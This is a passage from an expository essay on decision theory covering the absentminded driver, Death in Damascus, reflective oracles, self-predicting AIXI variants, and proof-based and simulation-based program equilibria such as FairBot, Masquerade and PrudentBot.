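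Other theorists reached 2/3 in other ways. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. That game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, but the driver can't use it because he doesn't know which agent he is. Joseph Halpern let the driver reconsider only at the first junction, so that a = 1. Piccione and Rubinstein object that if the driver infers from wanting to change his plan that he must be at the first junction, he should also infer something from not wanting to change it.

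Aumann and his coauthors had said that only wizardry would let the driver control the choice at the other junction. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it takes an equally "mysterious psychic process" to believe that a change now is a one-time event, when identical circumstances will come up later.

An agent that uses substitution can agree with them about later junctions and make the same claim about earlier ones, because whatever makes the driver revise q at the second junction would have made him revise it at the first. If q changes at both, the payoff is again 4q − 3q², which is highest when q is 2/3.

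In Piccione and Rubinstein's own variant, a program computes the driver's strategy at each junction. He can then type Y to accept the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a different probability from then on. Suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. The driver's typing is also the output of a procedure that runs at both junctions, so if he types N now, he would have typed it at the first junction too. The whole trip is then worth 1, against 4/3 if he always types Y. N looks better, with an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6, if he instead assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction.

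The figure of 1.6 is odd because the same plan was worth 4/3 at the bar. Adam Grove and Halpern pointed out that the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for the trip before leaving, but would refuse it as soon as he reached a junction. His valuation rises because trips that pass two junctions count twice when he averages over junctions. Dividing each trip's weight by the number of junctions on it brings the value back to 4/3. A driver who chose q to maximise the uncorrected average would continue with probability 0.53 and earn less per trip on average. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also finds that the driver's valuation changes at the junction, as he knew it would, and concludes that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

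### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a horse, rides through the night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the story into a decision problem in 1978. Death has already predicted where the man will be, and the man can stay or go:

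| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as fixed and chooses the best response to it. If the prediction is Aleppo, the best response is Damascus, and vice versa. So x = F(x) has no solution in definite choices. The same was true of the contrary agent in the last section, but here the agent is only trying to survive.

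Let p be the probability that he goes to Aleppo, and suppose he thinks that Death is in Aleppo with the same probability. Going is worth 100(1 − p) and staying is worth 100p. He should go if p is below 1/2 and stay if it is above 1/2. At 1/2 the two are equally good, so every mixture is a best reply, including a fair coin flip. The equation now has one fixed point, p = 1/2.

If the horse costs him the equivalent of 10, going is worth 90 − 100p and staying is still worth 100p. The fixed point moves to p = 0.45, where both are worth 45.

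An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who takes into account that they are choosing it. Richard Jeffrey introduced this condition. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If the players can predict each other, a player who decides on heads should expect the opponent to exploit that choice, and would then prefer tails. Tossing the coin is ratifiable. Similarly, in Damascus, neither staying nor going is ratifiable, but choosing between them at random with the right probabilities is.

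Brian Skyrms described how an agent might arrive at such a mixture by deliberating:

1. Start with some probability for each option.
2. Work out the value of each option, assuming that the predictor expects those probabilities.
3. Move some probability towards the options that do better than the current mixture.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

When the horse costs 10, a man who starts at p = 0.2 values going at 70 and staying at 20, so he raises p. If he starts at p = 0.7, he values going at 20 and staying at 70, so he lowers p. If he adjusts p in small enough steps, he settles at 0.45.

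Deliberation of this kind can end at a worse place than substitution. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has an example in which a demon predicts which of three boxes the agent will take and fills them accordingly:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
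| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts by thinking all three predictions equally likely, red looks best. As the agent leans towards red, the demon is more likely to have predicted red, so green looks better. Red looks better again once the probability of green exceeds 1/3. Deliberation therefore settles on red with probability 2/3 and green with probability 1/3, where each has an expected value of £110. Replacing every occurrence of the output with a variable instead gives £120 for red, £70 for green and £100 for transparent, so the agent takes the red box and gets £120. A causal decision theorist will say that this agent could have got £10 more by taking the green box.

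### After the coin has landed

A man who lets a coin decide still has to act on the result once he knows it. Suppose that the horse is free and that a fair coin has come up Aleppo. If Death could foresee the toss, the man now knows that Death is in Aleppo, so he wants to stay in Damascus and faces his original problem again. If Death couldn't foresee it, the two cities are still equally dangerous, so the man has no reason to prefer following the result to going against it, or the reverse.

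Skyrms's procedure has the same gap, because it ends with a set of probabilities, but the man has to be in one city or the other. A defender can answer that when the options in a mixture are equally good, any of them is acceptable. This seems right when Death can't foresee which one the man will pick, but it doesn't help when Death can.

An agent that replaces all occurrences has a simpler problem. If it considers only definite choices, Death is always in the same city as the man. With a free horse, staying and going are both worth 0, so the man needs a rule for breaking the tie. If the horse costs 10, staying is worth 0 and going is worth −10, so he stays in Damascus. The causal decision theorist objects that the man is then refusing to flee even though he expects Death in Damascus.

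If random choice is allowed too, the answer depends on how Death makes his prediction. Suppose Death runs the man's procedure himself and makes his own toss. The man survives when the two tosses differ, so the payoff is

100 × 2p(1 − p) − 10p = 190p − 200p²

This is highest at p = 0.475, where it is 45.125, compared with 45 for the ratifiable mixture, p = 0.45. But the better mixture isn't stable for a causal decision theorist. At p = 0.475, he values staying at 47.5 and going at 42.5, so he will want to ignore the coin when the result is Aleppo. If he always ignored it, Death would always find him in Damascus. To get the 45.125, he has to treat the toss as an observation, choose a policy for both results, and keep to it.

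### What the predictor knows about the coin

Death might predict a man who tosses coins in several ways. With the horse at 10, the best policies are:

| What Death does | Best chance of going to Aleppo | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees how the coin will land | 0 | 0 |
| Makes his own toss with the same odds | 0.475 | 45.125 |
| Waits in whichever city is more likely | 0.5 | 45 |
| Waits in both cities for anyone who randomises | 0 | 0 |

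In the first row, Death has the same random number as the man, so the two runs of the procedure agree again and a single x would have been enough. The coin is useful only if the predictor doesn't have its result.

In the last row, Death punishes randomising, and even the consistency equation for probabilities has no solution. If the man is certain to stay, Death is in Damascus and going is better. If he is certain to go, staying is better. If he mixes, he dies wherever he is, so he would rather stay and save the price of the horse, and no mixture is a best reply. The equation has no solution because Death's response jumps as soon as p, the probability of going, rises above 0.

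A jump can also leave the payoff equation without a best value. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. An agent that takes one box with probability q, for any q above 1/2, averages $1,000,000 + $1,000(1 − q). This average rises toward $1,000,500 as q falls toward 1/2 but never reaches it, because the box is empty when q is exactly 1/2. The earlier guarantee of a best option doesn't apply here, because it covered only finitely many options and a random source gives the agent infinitely many. Nozick prevented this problem in his original paper by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

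### An oracle for programs that ask about themselves

Randomness can also help with the regress from the first section, in which programs that try to predict each other run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues define an imaginary device O that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than t?" M may itself put questions to O, including questions about M. The device must follow these rules:

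- If the probability is greater than t, O answers 1 (yes).
- If it is less than t, O answers 0 (no).
- If it is exactly t, O may answer at random, with any odds.

A reflective oracle is a device that follows the rules for every such program. It differs from the halting oracle in an earlier section, which can predict ordinary programs but can't in general predict programs that use the halting oracle.

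The obvious threat is a program that asks what it will probably do and then does the opposite:

```
Opposite(): return 1 - O(Opposite, 1/2)
```

Let s be the probability that O answers 1, so that Opposite returns 1 with probability 1 − s. If 1 − s were above 1/2, O would have to answer 1 every time, but then Opposite would never return 1. If 1 − s were below 1/2, O would have to answer 0 every time, but then Opposite would always return 1. So 1 − s must be exactly 1/2, where the third rule allows O to answer at random, and O and Opposite each return 1 half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must answer this way.

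The program returns 1 with probability 1/2 because it queries O about a threshold of 1/2. With a threshold of 0.3, the same argument shows that it returns 1 with probability 0.3. The program can't avoid this result by checking whether its probability equals the threshold, because O's random answers in that case look just like ordinary ones. If O had a separate answer for "exactly 1/2", a program could respond to it by always returning 1, and the contradiction would recur.

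The obedient agent from the last section has a counterpart too:

```
Same(): return O(Same, 1/2)
```

This program can consistently return 1 always, never, or half the time. All three satisfy the rules, and different oracles can give different answers.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rules might still conflict somewhere among the infinitely many programs. To show that they don't, Fallenstein and colleagues treat the whole system as one large consistency equation. They begin with any assignment of two kinds of number, the probability that O answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program returns 1. They then revise every number using the others:

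1. For a question about M and t, the new number is 1 if M's current probability is above t and 0 if it is below. If it equals t, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. For a program whose first step is an ordinary instruction, the new number is the current one for the program that remains after that step.
3. If the first step is a coin toss or a question to O, the new number is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
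4. If the program has stopped, the new number is 1 or 0, according to its output.

An assignment gives a reflective oracle if this revision can leave it unchanged. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem that allows infinitely many numbers guarantees that such an assignment exists. The theorem requires that every assignment has at least one allowed revision, that any weighted average of two allowed revisions is also allowed, and that when assignments and their allowed revisions approach limits, the limiting revision is allowed for the limiting assignment.

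If Opposite is the only program, we can draw the argument as a graph, with the program's current probability of returning 1 on the horizontal axis and its revised probability on the vertical axis. The revised probability is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. If O had to give a definite answer at 1/2, the graph would jump over the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. The third rule fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2 and gives a fixed point there. When Death punished coin-tossers, nothing filled the jump, so there was no fixed point.

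This proof doesn't give a way to compute the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues give one for a finite set of questions that lead only to each other, with a limit on how many each program asks. They turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's probabilities. For a single question about a program that consults the oracle once, the game has three players.

### Which calls does an agent with an oracle replace?

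An agent can choose between outputs 1 and 0 by asking the oracle one question. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let u(1) and u(0) be the expected payoffs of the two outputs. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when output 1 is better. The agent returns the oracle's answer, O(E, 1/2). If the outputs tie, the agent may randomise. E can run a world that contains other agents of the same kind, because each stops after asking its own question.

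Fallenstein and colleagues define u causally, by replacing only the agent's own act. They prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, these agents defect. Dividing the usual payoffs by 5 gives 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 when only one defects. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4 if the copy cooperates and by 0.2 if it defects, so E returns 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and the oracle answers 0. If we replace the copy's move as well, and set both to the same definite move, E compares 0.6 with 0.2. It then returns 1 with probability 0.7, and both agents cooperate. The oracle answers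 correctly in both cases and removes the regress, but whoever writes E still has to decide which calls to replace.

### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work uses these oracles to build agents that are uncertain about their own future behaviour. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable, so it isn't part of any environment it considers, and it can't accurately model a world that contains another AIXI.

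Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. Players who reason this way can hold accurate beliefs about each other, and in a known repeated game they end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young's earlier work seemed to rule this out for games like Matching Pennies, because a player who maximises will randomise only if two options are exactly tied, and small arbitrary changes to the payoffs almost always break a tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow such changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the options exactly equal.

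Wyeth and colleagues apply the same construction to Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions, as it would predict anything else, instead of planning them. It then picks the current action that is best given that prediction. The original proposal assumed that Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers possible, but didn't construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one. They also note that the original formula, read literally, doesn't update on the action being considered, which would make the agent a kind of causal decision theorist for one step.

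*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the agent predict its observations and actions together, as parts of one universe. Its oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions, such as whether the next bit of the history is 1 with a probability greater than t, and it too may randomise only at the threshold. The agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about agents that resemble it, as an evidential decision theorist would, and can cooperate with its twin where the 2015 agents defect. However, the construction limits how often a program may consult the oracle for each action, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

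No program can be a reflective oracle, since we could then ask it about a program that does the opposite of its answer. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities, although nobody can tell at any given point how close the latest guess is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach for this reason, but considers the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

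Programs like Same have several consistent answers, so two players with different oracles could each be consistent and still predict each other wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption of a shared oracle is critical but hard to justify for separate players. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

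## What if the predictor is reasoning about the agent's reasoning?

Two players without a shared oracle can still predict each other if each can read the other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Y as the opponent's program, the world program is then:

```
1  U():
2      mine = A(source of Y)
3      theirs = Y(source of A)
4      return payoff(mine, theirs)
```

A can replace the call in line 2 with x. But line 3 has no call to A, only the text of A's code, which Y may run, compare with its own code, or try to prove something about. If we put x there, Y receives the word "cooperate" instead of a program, and we can't tell what it would return. So A has to put a program there, and the answer can depend on which program it picks.

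### One-line stand-ins

The third post of orthonormal's series *Decision Theories* starts with the simplest possible stand-ins. For each option a, the stand-in is the program "return a", which ignores its input. A then works like this:

1. For each option a, work out what Y does when it reads "return a".
2. Look up the payoff of a against that move.
3. Output the option with the highest payoff.

Spurious counterfactuals can't arise here, because A only proves things about how Y treats other programs, such as "return 2", and those facts don't depend on what A does.

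In Newcomb's problem, the predictor P fills the opaque box if P reads "return 1" and leaves it empty if P reads "return 2". The agent A gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so A takes one box. If P can follow this reasoning, P fills the box.

This is the "Idea 4" that the previous post warned about, and one of its two flaws appears when A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. When the copy reads "return cooperate", it works out that this program cooperates with anybody, so it defects and gets 5 instead of 3. When it reads "return defect", it defects and gets 1 instead of 0. Since the copy defects against both stand-ins, A values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1, so A defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. This happens because A has computed how its copy treats two programs that are nothing like A. The six steps from earlier got them 3 each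 by using the same x for both players' moves.

The other flaw appears when the predictor has limited ability. Suppose P fills the box only if it can prove that the agent takes one box. P can easily prove this for a one-line program, but A is longer and reasons about P, so P may fail to prove what A does. If it fails, it leaves the box empty. A still calculates that "return 1" earns the million, so it takes one box and gets nothing.

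### Checking how the opponent treats the real agent

An opponent can also set this trap on purpose. Suppose Y cooperates with a program whose full text is "return cooperate" and defects against everything else. A calculates a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates, but Y defects and A gets 0.

The post therefore requires a proof before A copies the most successful stand-in. A must prove that Y makes the same move against A's own code as against the stand-in. If A finds no proof, it outputs a default move from a Nash equilibrium. With this check, A defects against the trap. It also takes both boxes and collects the $1,000 when the predictor can't follow A's reasoning.

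But the check makes the two programs depend on each other again. A capable P fills the box if it can prove that A takes one box, and A takes one box if it can prove that P fills the box. It isn't obvious that either proof exists.

The check also doesn't help A when A meets its copy. The check can only stop A from imitating a stand-in, and neither of the one-line stand-ins gets the copy to cooperate.

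### Stand-ins that respond

The post's next step is to use stand-ins that try to deduce the opponent's move and then respond to it according to a fixed table. If the agent has n options and the opponent has m, there are nᵐ such tables. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four: always cooperate, always defect, do what the opponent does, and do the opposite. The third of these became known as FairBot:

```
FairBot(X):
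    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = cooperate": return cooperate
    return defect
```

PA is Peano arithmetic. A Newcomb predictor that fills the box only if it finds a proof is the same program with "fill the box" in place of "cooperate".

The post describes each stand-in as a deal that A could offer to Y. A looks for the deal that is best for itself among those Y would accept from the stand-in, checks that Y also accepts it from A, and then does its part. Each learns of the offer by reading the other's code, so they exchange no messages.

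### Why two FairBots cooperate

As an earlier section showed, two programs that return each other's move could consistently both cooperate or both defect. FairBot also tries to match its opponent, but it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With this requirement, two FairBots always cooperate with each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give the argument in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* and credit it to Vladimir Slepnev.

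We call the two players F₁ and F₂ so that the argument doesn't rely on them having the same code. Let p be "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and q be "F₂ cooperates with F₁". As before, □ means "PA proves that".

1. By the code of F₁, □q → p. By the code of F₂, □p → q.
2. If PA proves "p and q", it proves each of them separately, so □(p and q) → (□p and □q).
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give □(p and q) → (p and q).
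4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves whatever it can show would be true if provable. So PA proves "p and q".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both players cooperate. This is the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that made an agent take the $5 bill, but here it produces the better outcome.

Mutual cooperation depends on which statement the program acts on. Consider a program that defects if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of this program both defect, which we can show by replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the four lines. This happens even though the program seems more cooperative than FairBot, since it cooperates when it finds no proof.

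Proof also changes what happens to consistency equations. The obedient agent gave x = x, which has two solutions, and the contrary agent gave x = 3 − x, which has none. FairBot against its copy gives

p ↔ □p

in which the unknown on the right occurs only inside □. Barasz and colleagues use two theorems of modal logic to show that equations of this kind always have a solution, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Here the solution is that p is true. Even the contrary version, p ↔ ¬□p, has one. It describes a program that cooperates unless PA proves that it does. If PA proved this, the program would defect and PA would have proved a falsehood. So, as long as PA proves only truths, there is no proof and the program cooperates.

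LaVictoire and colleagues contrast this with a 2011 method by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which looks for fixed points of the players' actual moves and, in many interesting cases, finds several or none. When players instead act on proofs about each other's moves, the outcome can be calculated mechanically, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does so.

FairBot cooperates with a version of itself written in another programming language, and even with one that uses a different proof system, as long as both systems can prove what a common core such as PA proves. In an extreme case given by LaVictoire and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent.

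If PA proves only truths, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

### The flaw in the original proof

The third post combined these parts into one program, later named Masquerade because it tries on stand-ins like masks. The program works out how each stand-in does against the opponent, picks the one that earns the most, makes the check, and copies that stand-in's move. The post argued that two such programs would cooperate by Löb's theorem, much as two FairBots do, but the post now opens with a warning that this result is flawed as written.

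The trouble starts when Masquerade plays FairBot, which cooperates only if PA can prove that Masquerade cooperates. For that, PA has to prove that Masquerade won't prefer the mask DefectBot, the program that always defects. DefectBot would earn 5 if FairBot cooperated with it, but FairBot would do so only if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. We can see that this won't happen, but PA can't prove that it won't, because PA can't prove its own consistency. PA therefore can't rule out that Masquerade will find a proof that DefectBot earns 5, choose that mask and defect.

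One player could be given a stronger proof system than the other, which would let it prove the weaker system consistent. This helps when the players are different programs, but not when Masquerade plays its copy, because each player's system would need to be stronger than the other's.

The stand-in that does the opposite causes another problem. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. When it plays FairBot with the same proof system, neither finds a proof, so FairBot defects and the stand-in cooperates. But proving this outcome takes a stronger proof system than theirs, so Masquerade can't rule out that the stand-in does very well.

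### The repair

Orthonormal at first abandoned the approach, then published a repaired version that uses a sequence of proof systems. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each system can prove the consistency of the earlier ones but not its own.

The repaired Masquerade uses only two masks in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot and a new FairBot:

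```
FairBot(X):
    for n = 0, 1, 2, ... up to a fixed limit:
        if PA+n proves "X(FairBot) = cooperate": return cooperate
        if PA+n proves "X(FairBot) = defect": return defect
    return defect
```

PA+0 is PA itself. The old FairBot defected only after its search had failed, and only a stronger program could prove that the search would fail. The new FairBot defects as soon as it proves that its opponent defects, so a program can predict it by going one step up the ladder. At each step, the new FairBot has to look for a proof that its opponent cooperates before looking for a proof that it defects. Otherwise it might find the proof that it and its copy both defect, as the trusting-looking program did.

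Masquerade then does the following against an opponent X:

1. For each mask, go up the ladder until some PA+n proves what the mask and X do against each other.
2. Pick the mask with the highest payoff.
3. If that payoff is no better than mutual defection, defect.
4. Otherwise, go up the ladder looking for a proof that X makes the same move against Masquerade as against the mask. If there is one, make the mask's move. If not, defect.

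| Opponent | DefectBot mask earns | FairBot mask earns | Masquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5 | 3 | defects |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | defects |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | cooperates |
| Masquerade | 1 | 3 | cooperates |

The last row depends on the rows above it, because a Masquerade that faces its copy has to know how the copy treats each mask. Orthonormal's proof goes up the ladder in the same order:

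| Result | Lowest system used in the proof |
|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

In the last step, PA+4 can prove that both players reach the check with the FairBot mask, because it can confirm everything that PA+3 proved. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots.

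In the comments on the proof, one reader asked how PA+3 could know that FairBot's searches lower on the ladder wouldn't find a proof of defection first. Orthonormal called this a real problem, then accepted another reader's answer to it. A commenter also pointed out that if each search has a length limit, a search might be just long enough to prove the premises of the Löb argument but not the conclusion. Orthonormal planned a version in which each step up the ladder corresponds to an exponentially longer search. The repair is plausible and several careful people checked it, but the support for it comes from a forum discussion.

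### Shorter programs that do the same

In the same comments, Wei Dai proposed a much simpler program called OpportunisticBot. It makes a short search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds one. If the short search fails, it makes a much longer one and cooperates if that finds a proof. Otherwise it defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the short search succeeds, so OpportunisticBot defects and gets 5. Against its copy, the long search can go through every short proof and establish that both short searches fail. By the Löb argument, both copies then cooperate.

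OpportunisticBot fails to exploit a program that wastes time before cooperating unconditionally, because its short search fails and it then cooperates. Orthonormal disliked this because OpportunisticBot would have done better by stopping its search sooner. But Wei Dai also found a slow version of FairBot that OpportunisticBot cooperates with and Masquerade, as written, doesn't.

LaVictoire and colleagues have a program that doesn't depend on search time in this way:

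```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = cooperate"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = defect":
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

The second condition tests whether X would also cooperate with DefectBot, a program that always defects. If it would, there is no reason to reward it. FairBot passes because PA+1 can prove that it defects against DefectBot, and FairBot and PrudentBot then cooperate through the usual circle of proofs. PrudentBot also passes its own test in the same way. If the second condition used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot would fail it and defect against a copy of itself.

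| Program | Always-cooperator | Always-defector | Exact copy | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line stand-ins | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | cooperates | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a stand-in. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program X of this type considers only proofs about how its opponent treats X, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that the unconditional cooperator cooperates with X, so X can't tell the two opponents apart unless it checks how they would treat another program. Besides filling the space where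 a program has to go, the stand-ins from the third post therefore provide information that A can't get by reasoning about itself.

LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly case to answer the objection that defecting against an unconditional cooperator is unkind. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a full outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the virus is an unconditional cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return.

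No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot defects against PrudentBot, and a program could get TrollBot to cooperate only by cooperating with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and didn't find one.

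### Choosing which program to submit

CliqueBot, which cooperates only with identical code, is the oldest of these programs. McAfee described it as a formula in 1984, and Howard wrote it in BASIC in 1988. Howard was interested in Anatol Rapoport's 1960s argument that a rational player should cooperate because an equally rational opponent will reach the same answer. CliqueBot replaces the assumption that the players think alike with a comparison of their code.

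In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz treated the choice of program as a move in a larger game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two CliqueBots are an example, because a player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

Tennenholtz proved that many other outcomes are possible too. Roughly, players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by mixing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, so in one program equilibrium the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates a third of the time. The first gets 1 on average and the second gets 4.33. The programs enforce this by comparing code and punishing any departure.

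Being able to read each other's code lets players cooperate but doesn't guarantee it, because the bad outcomes also remain equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if a game has a Nash equilibrium in definite moves, the programs that always make those moves form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium.

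With so many possible outcomes, players may disagree about which one to aim for. A commenter on the third post considered an opponent that cooperates with probability 99%, but only if A cooperates with certainty. If A accepts, it averages 2.97 and the opponent 3.02. This is far better for A than mutual defection, but if A is known to accept such terms, everyone will offer them. The post's version of the program would refuse if the opponent was also willing to settle for full mutual cooperation. But if two programs each accept only the best deal for themselves, and those deals differ, both programs defect.

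A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. Another commenter pointed out that the real game is between the programmers, who make a binding commitment when they submit their code. Game theorists have long known that binding commitments solve most such dilemmas. A programmer who knows that the opponent has submitted FairBot does better to submit FairBot than DefectBot, because that choice causes the opponent's FairBot to cooperate. The programmer doesn't need a view about what an agent controls after a prediction. Program equilibrium therefore shows that programs which act as if they had replaced their output in both places can be stable, even if they aren't copies of each other. It doesn't show that an agent should make this replacement when the opponent has already read its code.

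The commitment is also real only if the code that the opponent reads is complete and actually makes the decision. The commenter asked how anyone could know this about a real opponent. Barasz and colleagues concede that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and that the computations might be hopelessly long. They claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible.

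### Running the opponent instead

Proving how a program behaves can be infeasible even when running it is easy. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives large neural networks as an example. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (GroundedFairBot for short) from the first section needs no proofs, because it runs its opponent whenever it doesn't cooperate outright.

To see how long this takes when two of them play, let L be the average number of programs in the chain, counting the one that starts it. That program always runs. With probability 1 − ε, it starts another program, which is in exactly the same position and so adds L more on average:

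L = 1 + (1 − ε)L

Solving this gives L = 1/ε. At ε = 10%, the chain averages ten programs. The probability that a chain goes beyond k programs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, so at ε = 1%, fewer than one chain in a hundred gets past 500.

The opponent has little reason to defect. Against GroundedFairBot, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. At ε = 1% this is 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply as long as ε is at most one third, even if the opponent could defect only some of the time. A smaller ε gives more protection but takes more computing time. GroundedFairBot always remains somewhat exploitable, and like FairBot, it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody.

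*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that GroundedFairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and that this is an equilibrium. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it certainly cooperates if FairBot does. If PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and therefore GroundedFairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that GroundedFairBot cooperates.

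### What simulation can and can't sustain

The chain of simulations is like a repeated game. The innermost program plays the first round, each program further out plays the next, and each round has probability ε of being the last. GroundedFairBot plays this game by copying the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld's method allows other rules too, but a program has access to only one earlier round, so it can respond only to the opponent's last move.

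This is sometimes not enough. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* has a game in which players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If player 1 does nothing and the others cooperate, each player gets 6. Player 2's payoffs show what it takes to keep this going:

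| What the others do | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does nothing, player 3 cooperates | 6 | 11 |
| Player 1 takes from player 2, player 3 cooperates | 3 | 8 |
| Player 1 takes from player 2, player 3 defects | 0 | 5 |

Player 2 gains by defecting unless both of the others punish it. Player 3 can punish only by defecting, so player 1 may see two defectors and needs to know who started. If player 1 simulates just one of them, chosen at random, and that player defects, player 1 can't tell whether it is cheating or punishing. If player 1 simulates both, the simulations multiply without end, as in the first section.

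The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the program's round. If T is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, in each earlier round. To put a program in an earlier round, it deletes numbers from the front of the list. If T is 3, deleting three numbers gives round 0, deleting two gives round 1, and deleting one gives round 2. The simulated programs can't detect that their list has been shortened.

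Every program now has the same round number and the complete history, and stops after at most T levels. With this method, players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by mixing their moves, as long as each gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Player 1 can see who defected first, so the outcome that gives everyone 6 is an equilibrium.

The programs are certain to stop, but they may take a long time. If they don't store results for reuse, each extra round multiplies the number of runs by n + 1, where n is the number of players. With three players, T = 10 requires 4¹⁰ runs, which is over a million, and T averages 99 when ε = 1%.

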